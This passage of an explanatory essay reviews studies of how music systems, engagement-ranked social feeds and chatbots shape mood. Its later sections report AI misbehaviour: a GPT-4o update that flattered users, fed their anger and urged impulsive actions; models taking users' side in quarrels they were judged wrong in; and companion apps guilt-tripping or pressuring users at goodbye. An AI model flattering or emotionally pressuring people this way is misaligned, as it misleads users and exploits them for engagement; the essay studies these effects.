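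Zhang and colleagues tested the decoder on recordings from a public dataset of 32 people watching music videos, using people it had not trained on. It classified valence correctly 76.8% of the time and arousal 72.4% of the time. Those results are respectable, but the update formula requires a measure of how pleasant a mood is, not just its category. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the decoder's numerical estimates scored only 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal. The loop could therefore make quite precise adjustments based on a poor measurement of the person's current mood.

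Zhang and colleagues then ran a small pilot in which each participant tried four kinds of music without knowing which was which. Estimated valence rose by an average of 0.22 with MindMelody and 0.18 with a human-selected playlist. The standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.07, so the difference of 0.04 is smaller than the spread within either condition. MindMelody could still have a small real advantage, since each person heard both, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of participants needed to judge this. Participants rated MindMelody slightly more helpful than the playlist, at 4.18 against 4.01 out of 5, but found the playlist more natural. Zhang and colleagues call this a non-clinical pilot and don't claim it validates a therapy.

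The changes in valence were also estimated from brain readings, the same kind of evidence the system uses to steer. If the decoder wrongly classifies a reaction to loud or fast music as pleasure, MindMelody will steer toward that reaction and record a success. Asking people how they felt before and after each piece would have provided a separate check.

The same technology can also leave the steering to the listener. Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019), in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*, built a system with no target mood. It plays listeners happy and sad music for about three minutes, learns how their brain activity differs between the two, and turns their current state into music that changes with it. A listener who wants happier music has to become happier, for example by recalling a good memory. In a pilot with five people, participants seemed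 able to change the music on purpose this way. The pilot was too small to show that the system improves mood, but the design lets listeners hear what the system is reading and decide what to do about it.

### What carries over to assistants

An assistant can easily have the same conversation about goals. It could ask the tenant who is preparing to call her landlord whether she wants to calm down or stay angry until the call is over. It could then tell her what it plans to do and let her change the plan, as the transplant patients did in their third session.

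The clinical results don't transfer easily. In the trials Cochrane reviewed, people with depression had between eight and 48 sessions over six to 12 weeks. An effect of 0.97 from such a course is no evidence about what a playlist or a ten-minute chat will do for someone having a bad day. A therapist who meets a client every week can also notice that the plan is failing. Venkatesan and colleagues suggest combining apps with oversight by music therapists, which would keep some of that attention. Help from software is worth having because the United States has only about 11,000 certified music therapists, which Venkatesan and colleagues estimate is enough to meet less than 1% of potential demand.

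Matching a mood is also riskier in words than in music. Cello music can match the tenant's anger without implying that she is right about her deposit. An assistant that matches her anger may end up agreeing that her landlord is a crook, whether or not he is, and may then have to take some of that back to calm her down. It would do better to acknowledge her anger and ask to see the lease.

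## How engagement-optimized feeds affect mood without a stated target

Unlike music therapists and mood apps, a social media feed usually has no target mood, and its code may never mention feelings. It can still favor some moods over others, because it ranks posts by what people are likely to do, and people act differently when a post has made them angry.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, a trained model predicts what this person will do with each of the posts it could show. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and watching a video, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The software multiplies each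 prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

Companies can set the weights very unevenly. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to an analysis quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X, formerly Twitter, released newer code in January 2026. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives weights from X's code in which a reply counts ten times as much as a like, and copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. People reply much less often than they like, so replies need a larger weight to affect the ranking, and the difference doesn't mean that X values one reply as highly as ten likes.

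Here is an invented example that uses those ratios. A feed has two posts to show a user. In one, a friend writes that she is recovering well from surgery. In the other, a stranger insults the user's home town.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a reply (weight 10) | Chance of copying the link (weight 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's recovery | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
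| Stranger's insult | 2% | 8% | 0.5% | 1.02 |

If a user would much rather hear about her friend but is four times as likely to reply to a stranger's insult, a feed that ranks posts by likely replies will show the insult first.

A feed can also count signs of dislike. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that Twitter's formula gave a high weight to the chance that someone would click "not interested". If that click had a weight of −20 in the example, the insult would rank below the friend's news whenever the predicted chance of a click was above 2.4%. But a person writing an angry reply may not think to look for the button.

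If a user keeps replying to insults, the feed will show her more of them, and irritation becomes its implicit target. For someone who mostly replies to puppy videos, the implicit target might be contentment. To find out which moods a feed produces, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure how they feel.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users in an experiment described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). The feed left out some friends' posts that contained positive words for one group, and some that contained negative words for another. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

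People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny. The largest was a drop in positive words of about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. That is 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

Kramer and his colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they measured words, not feelings. Someone whose friends sound subdued may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Word counts can also be wrong, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The researchers argued that even a tiny effect matters on a service as large as Facebook, which is true if the effect is on feelings.

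The experiment became famous mainly because nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and his colleagues wrote that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. PNAS, the journal that published the study, later issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about whether users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out.

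Users can't learn from a general data policy that Facebook may hide their friends' good news to see whether their mood worsens, so accepting the policy didn't mean agreeing to this test. Facebook's defenders could say that the company changed its feed all the time and that this test was unusual only because it was published. That is a good reason to examine the other tests more closely, but it doesn't show that users agreed to this one.

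### What Twitter's ranking did to readers

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's actual ranking. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets each person's engagement-ranked feed would have shown, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant read the tweets in random order and reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy each one made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

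The engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations. They also raised anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each and sadness by 0.09. For political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.37. Milli and colleagues had correctly predicted that readers would feel happier, but had also expected them to feel less angry. They had reasoned that companies keep whatever makes people come back, and that pleasant feelings would do so. The ranking seems to have favored strong feelings in general, and anger most of all.

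People can want to see a tweet that angers them. A tenant might be glad to read about a landlord who keeps people's deposits, even though it makes her furious. So it helps that Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see. Overall, readers slightly preferred Twitter's engagement-ranked tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed's selection by 0.18 standard deviations.

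Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. However, people rated these tweets after reading them, whereas a real feed has to be ranked beforehand. The third feed also contained less political hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. Milli and colleagues could greatly reduce attacks on the other side by favoring less hostile tweets whenever a reader's ratings were tied.

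The audit measured how people reacted to individual tweets as they read them, and these people had been asked to examine every tweet. In psychology, such reactions are called emotions rather than moods. Anger at a tweet might turn into a bad mood that lasts all evening, or it might be gone by the next tweet.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured feelings both during use and afterward in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for political violence, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The users saw their ordinary feeds for three days. Then, for a week, the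 extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

People in both experiments occasionally found a short survey in their feed. Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower and their sadness 3.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Those shown more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected calm or excitement. If the standard deviation of the ratings is about 25 points, which is a guess, a 5-point difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, close to the result of the Twitter audit.

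The position of the survey probably made the effects look larger. In the first experiment, the survey came just after the place where a hostile post had been, so people with an unchanged feed had just scrolled past a hostile post, while the others hadn't. This placement measures how people feel right after such a post well, but it measures their average feelings over an hour on X less well.

After the trial, participants reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, and the groups didn't differ reliably. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. They may well be right, but each experiment had only several hundred people, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

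Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. That makes it less likely that they tailored their answers to please the researchers. It also means that someone can change how angry a person feels by rearranging their feed, without the person realizing it.

### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested for longer-lasting effects by removing the feed altogether. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. About a quarter were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed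 and anxious over the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Facebook result is solid, but the Instagram result didn't meet the researchers' own standard after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations for psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large. The average effect in seven earlier, much smaller trials of quitting social media was 0.11.

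The effect on some people may be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result fits a common worry about young women and Instagram.

People who quit Facebook or Instagram mostly spent the time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used its app 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram replaced all of the lost time with other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those affect mood in similar ways, putting the phone down might help more than switching apps.

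The trial can't show how much of the effect came from ranking, either, because quitting Facebook also removes birthday reminders, family arguments and other people's photos. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and all participants knew which group they were in.

### Two large trials from 2026

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the ranking alone in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Their wellbeing was 0.033 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on wellbeing either.

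This doesn't rule out harm. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of switching on the engagement-optimized feed between an improvement of 0.04 and a decline of 0.10. An effect as large as that of leaving Facebook would fall well within that range. The survey also measured life satisfaction, which may change more slowly than mood.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched to the algorithm began following more of the political activists it showed them, and tended to keep following them after the algorithm was switched off. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects earlier recommendations, and switching the algorithm off doesn't return users to where they would have been without it. The same applies to the chronological feeds in the Twitter audit, so the audit may understate the effect of ranking over the years.

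*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 9,386 people used a browser extension that ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some kept their ordinary feeds, while the others got one of five new rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and moral outrage down. Another inserted news from reliable sources.

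The new rankings reduced political hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The wellbeing survey covered mood quite directly, asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, energetic and rested. People's reported experiences on the three sites, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, got worse by 0.038. Most of that decline came from the ranking that added news and from one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

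This partly conflicts with Piccardi's results. Stray and colleagues also put questions in people's feeds, including whether reading the site that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted, and found no reliable effect. They say that few people answered. The questions also appeared at most once a week, on whichever site the person opened first, and not where a hostile post had just been. The extension didn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. One would expect weaker effects under these conditions, but the trial still doesn't support the hope that moving hostile posts down makes people feel better for long.

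The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Change | What people reported or did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Fewer positive posts for a week | Positive words in their own posts | Down 0.02 SD |
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement ranking instead of chronological | Anger at each tweet | Up 0.27 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts for a week | Anger while scrolling | Down 5 points of 100, perhaps 0.2 SD |
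| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Facebook | Feelings over four weeks | Better by 0.060 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Instagram | Feelings over four weeks | Better by 0.041 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on for seven weeks | Satisfaction with life | No clear effect (worse by 0.033 SD) |
| Stray and colleagues | New rankings for up to five months | Experiences on the sites | Worse by 0.038 SD |

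Even standard deviations aren't perfectly comparable here. In the Twitter audit, they reflect how much reactions vary from one tweet to the next, while in the deactivation trial they reflect how much people differ in how they felt over a month. But feeds clearly affect emotions for a moment, while their measured effects on anything lasting are small or undetectable. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could still matter for a service with billions of users, especially if much of the effect is concentrated among some of them.

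### Why more use need not mean more benefit

People may use a feed more even if its ranking doesn't serve them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company can misread greater use in this way even if it cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped that someone would take them away.

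In one model of feed use, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side gets an average value *v* from each post and gives up *W*, the value of what she could otherwise do in that time. After each post, there is a probability *q* that she still has some use for the feed. Otherwise, further posts are worth nothing to her. But each post has a probability *p* of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one before she can think about leaving.

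She will see 1/(1 − *q*) useful posts on average. After that, she will see another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts that only waste her time. Her expected benefit from a visit is therefore

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
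| Very tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| More useful | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 9 |

Making the feed either more tempting or more useful lengthens the visit. A company that tracks only the number of posts seen would count visits of 19 and 21 posts as similar successes, though one leaves the user worse off than if she had stayed away and the other doubles her benefit.

The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and it can anticipate what will happen if she does. Once *p* passes about 0.83 in this example, she is better off not opening it at all. The company would see her use rise steadily and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

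The model doesn't treat every impulse as harmful. A host has no reason to hide the salad from a guest who keeps reaching for it. But the model assumes that a person's considered preferences are the real ones, and critics of nudging object to a similar assumption. Someone who plans to read one article and spends 20 minutes laughing at cat videos may later decide that the plan was the mistake.

### Whether use reveals value

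The best defense of engagement ranking is that how people spend their time may be better evidence of what they value than what they say they want. They may say they want thoughtful articles because it sounds respectable. They are also adults who could close the app.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall. Facebook users also wanted money to leave. Of the 673,388 who clicked on the invitation to the deactivation study, only 43,249 agreed to leave for $25 a week and finished enrolling, though many of the others may just have lost interest in the survey. People can also reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for something else. Someone might put up with the irritation of Facebook because her daughter's school announces closures there.

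But if use measured value well, more use should generally come with more satisfaction, and several results don't fit. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet users in the audit liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Gauthier's participants used X more with the algorithm on and were no more satisfied with their lives. In Stray's trial, the new rankings raised time on X by about 19 seconds a day and lowered it on Facebook by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. Taken as a measure of value, this would mean that the rankings improved X and made the other two worse. People's reports about the three sites together got slightly worse. (That combined score could hide an improvement on X.)

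People's use of a feed is evidence that they get something from it, but it is much weaker evidence that a change which increases use has made them better off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies combine behavior with other information to learn which content people consume on impulse and which they value on reflection. Asking users, as Milli did, is one way to get that information.

The time figures also suggest that companies could try making their feeds less infuriating without losing much use. Moving hostile posts had no measurable effect on how much Piccardi's participants used X, and Stray's rankings changed use by less than half a minute a day on each site. A company that says it would lose its audience by making such a change should have to show evidence.

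### A filter that only the user can switch on

Users can also change the feed on their own phones. Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026), in *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, built an Android app that makes Instagram videos less emotionally arousing as they play. A small model analyzes one frame in 60 and adjusts the color, contrast, sharpness and similar properties of the whole picture, usually making it look muted, like an old photograph. The model runs on the phone, so no company can control it from outside. The app shows when the filter is active, and only the user can turn it on or off.

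In a test of the filter, 54 people rated 12 Instagram photographs with and without it. At the recommended strength, the average arousal rating fell from 4.55 to 4.36, about 0.10 standard deviations. Turning the pictures gray, which many phones can already do, lowered it to 4.19, but people thought the gray pictures looked worse. The filter also made the pictures slightly less pleasant, so a system that scored only valence would count it as a failure.

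The user can choose whether to steer their mood, but the designers set the direction. The current version has a fixed strength and always aims to lower arousal, because Rochi and colleagues want to help people spend less time online. It will dull both a friend's wedding video and footage of a street fight, and it does nothing about an infuriating caption. The same method could make videos more exciting, and Rochi and colleagues warn that a company could use it that way without telling anyone. They consider transparency and user control prerequisites for any use.

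Nobody has tested whether this filter makes people scroll less, but it might, because an earlier and much slower method reduced the time people spent on a feed. Letting users switch the filter off could be a weakness. A user might turn it on before opening Instagram, acting from what Kleinberg calls the considered side, and then let the impulsive side take over and turn it off when the videos look dull.

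## How conversational assistants affect mood, and what trials found

A conversational assistant composes each reply for one person, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. Suppose a woman tells an assistant late one evening that she has failed her driving test for the third time. The assistant can say warmly that it is sorry. It can validate her feelings by saying anyone would be upset, or reframe the result by noting that she made one serious mistake this time instead of four. It can joke about parallel parking, or distract her by asking about the holiday she is planning. It can also prolong the chat by ending every reply with a question, which may give her welcome company or may only keep her up late.

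People do all of this for their friends, and Gross's model of emotion regulation includes both reframing and distraction. Validation is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the assistant tells her that the examiner must have been unfair, without knowing anything about the examiner, that is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. It might cheer her up, but it might also lead her to take a fourth test without any more practice.

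### How preference training affects tone

An assistant's tone comes partly from written instructions and partly from preference training. In a common version, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give replies scores that predict these choices:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

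The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly.

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The formula then scores the warmer reply 0.2 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.55. The warmer reply scores higher every time, not just 55% of the time, so training keeps pushing toward warmth until something holds it back, such as a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. A slight preference among raters can therefore have a large effect on tone. Raters also judge each reply as soon as they read it, so they can't take into account how the fourth driving test went.

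OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much, according to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and thought that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But it had made several changes at once, so the new reward probably contributed to the problem, though this is unproven.

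The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. As with the feeds, the resulting effect on users' mood was an implicit target.

### A trial of warmth in measured doses

The best evidence on what warmth does over time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied it inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then trained a single list of numbers, *v*, that made the first kind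 of reply more likely when they added it partway through the model, and the second kind more likely when they subtracted it. A multiplier, λ, set the dose:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × *v*

At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and acted as though it cared about the friendship. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Engineers call *v* a steering vector, but it steers the model, not the user. A model given an ordinary written instruction to be friendly will often stop if the user asks. In simulated tests, the vector's effect largely persisted despite such requests.

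The trial ran in the spring of 2025 with 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and race. Each person talked with one of five versions of the model (λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model had notes on their earlier conversations. About nine in ten people finished the trial.

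The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The ratings are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversation was | 7.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference (0.2 points higher) |
| How pleasant people felt afterward | 2.5 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
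| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 SD) |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (0.04 SD better) |

Only the people who discussed personal matters rated their mood, before and after each conversation. The boost faded over the month. Mood after talking with a relationship-seeking version fell by 0.12 points per session. It fell by 0.04 with a relationship-avoiding version, which could be due to chance. If both declines were steady, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions shrank from about 3.3 points to about 1.8 over 20 sessions, so it may not have disappeared.

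There was a larger change in how engaging people found the model. The warmer versions led by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder ones more. This is a problem for preference training, which typically relies on ratings of single conversations, because first-day ratings would have made the advantage of warmth look almost three times as large as it was a month later.

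Participants' sadness at parting grew by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Over the same period, their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and leaving at once. Although the extra time was unpaid, 44% said goodbye.

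Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that new models were warmer each year. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

The measure of emotional health combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which excludes even an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook (0.06). In a general population, a month with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one probably makes almost no difference to emotional health. It could still matter for people who are very lonely or who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

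Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the model while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of developing dependence. It was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a relationship-seeking version than among those who had a relationship-avoiding one. The 23% probably overestimates how many people were becoming dependent. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it was a reaction to the end of the trial.

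Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, because they needed a model whose internal numbers they could change. It was far smaller than the leading systems of 2025. Current assistants are better company and give better advice, so the appeal of their warmth might fade more slowly, or their help might do people some lasting good.

One comparison in the paper is much weaker than the rest. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the same health questions about a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed politics every weekday scored 0.09 standard deviations better on emotional health, while people who had discussed personal matters scored about the same. (The 0.09 figure is close to the bottom of its published confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.) Participants in both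 studies came from the same pool of volunteers, but they weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, so the comparison doesn't show that discussing politics with a chatbot improves emotional health.

In the month-long study, people randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

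### Agreement

The warmer versions also agreed with users more. On standard tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Kirk's trial therefore tested warmth and agreement together. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. They then used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. Newer models may do better, and Reddit's voters aren't always right, but the voters are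 unlikely to have been wrong in half of these cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a sycophantic model or one more likely to disagree. Afterward, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

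This experiment can't show which group had the more accurate view, because nobody knew who was at fault. It also had no group that thought about the quarrel without a model, so some of the gap may have come from the non-sycophantic model making people too ready to apologize. The two other experiments partly address this by using imaginary quarrels in which the forum had judged the person to be wrong. In those, sycophantic replies had larger effects in the same direction. But the participants were judging someone else's behavior as if it were their own, and all three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

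One of the experiments with imaginary quarrels compared replies in a warm, human style with replies in a neutral, machine-like style. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person also had no detectable effect. So a friendly tone seems fairly harmless here, and making an assistant sound more like a machine would not fix the problem.

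Even so, people trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher. A company that trained its assistant on those ratings would teach it to take the user's side.

### Following advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, and 60% of the hobby group said they had followed its advice about hobbies. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the model's advice.

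These are self-reports, and people may say out of politeness that they took advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. Still, an assistant can affect more than a user's immediate mood. If it tells a man to confront his brother and he does, his mood for the next month may depend on how that conversation goes.

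Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of mood and wellbeing than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which could be due to chance. Depression or anxiety scores had clearly worsened for about 6% to 8% of people in every group.

An early dip in mood isn't evidence that the advice was bad, because talking about a failing marriage is less pleasant than talking about fishing. An assistant that aimed for the best mood at the end of each chat would learn to change the subject to fishing. In this trial, that would have neither measurably helped nor harmed people a few weeks later. The trial can't show whether talking with an assistant is better than not talking with one, because the comparison group also talked with an assistant.

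Giving the model users' background and questionnaire answers helped slightly. Those users followed its advice more often, 78% against 74%, and their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher. In Kirk's trial, giving the model notes on earlier conversations made no difference to emotional or social health.

### Pressure at goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, try to stop users from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation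 runs as a wellness service, never did this.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters, so some of the pressure may have come from a character's role, such as a jealous boyfriend, rather than from a company policy of keeping people online. But these companies earn more when people stay longer, so they had little reason to remove that pressure.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages, after which people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

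| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (described in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The last of these replies obviously appeals to guilt, but guilt did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained why they stayed after a promise of one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five kinds of pressure. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages after any of them. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back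 after eight that evening.

Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually arises in close relationships, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The tactics also put the company at risk of losing users. In another of their experiments, people who saw such messages felt more manipulated and were more inclined to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

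### People who confide in companions

Outside trials, people choose how much to talk to a chatbot and what about, which makes the results much harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by MIT and OpenAI that provides evidence on both assigned and self-chosen use. In it, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a detectable effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

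People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have had more time and reason to chat. The trial can't show which, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount. It also can't show the effect of having a chatbot, because every group had one.

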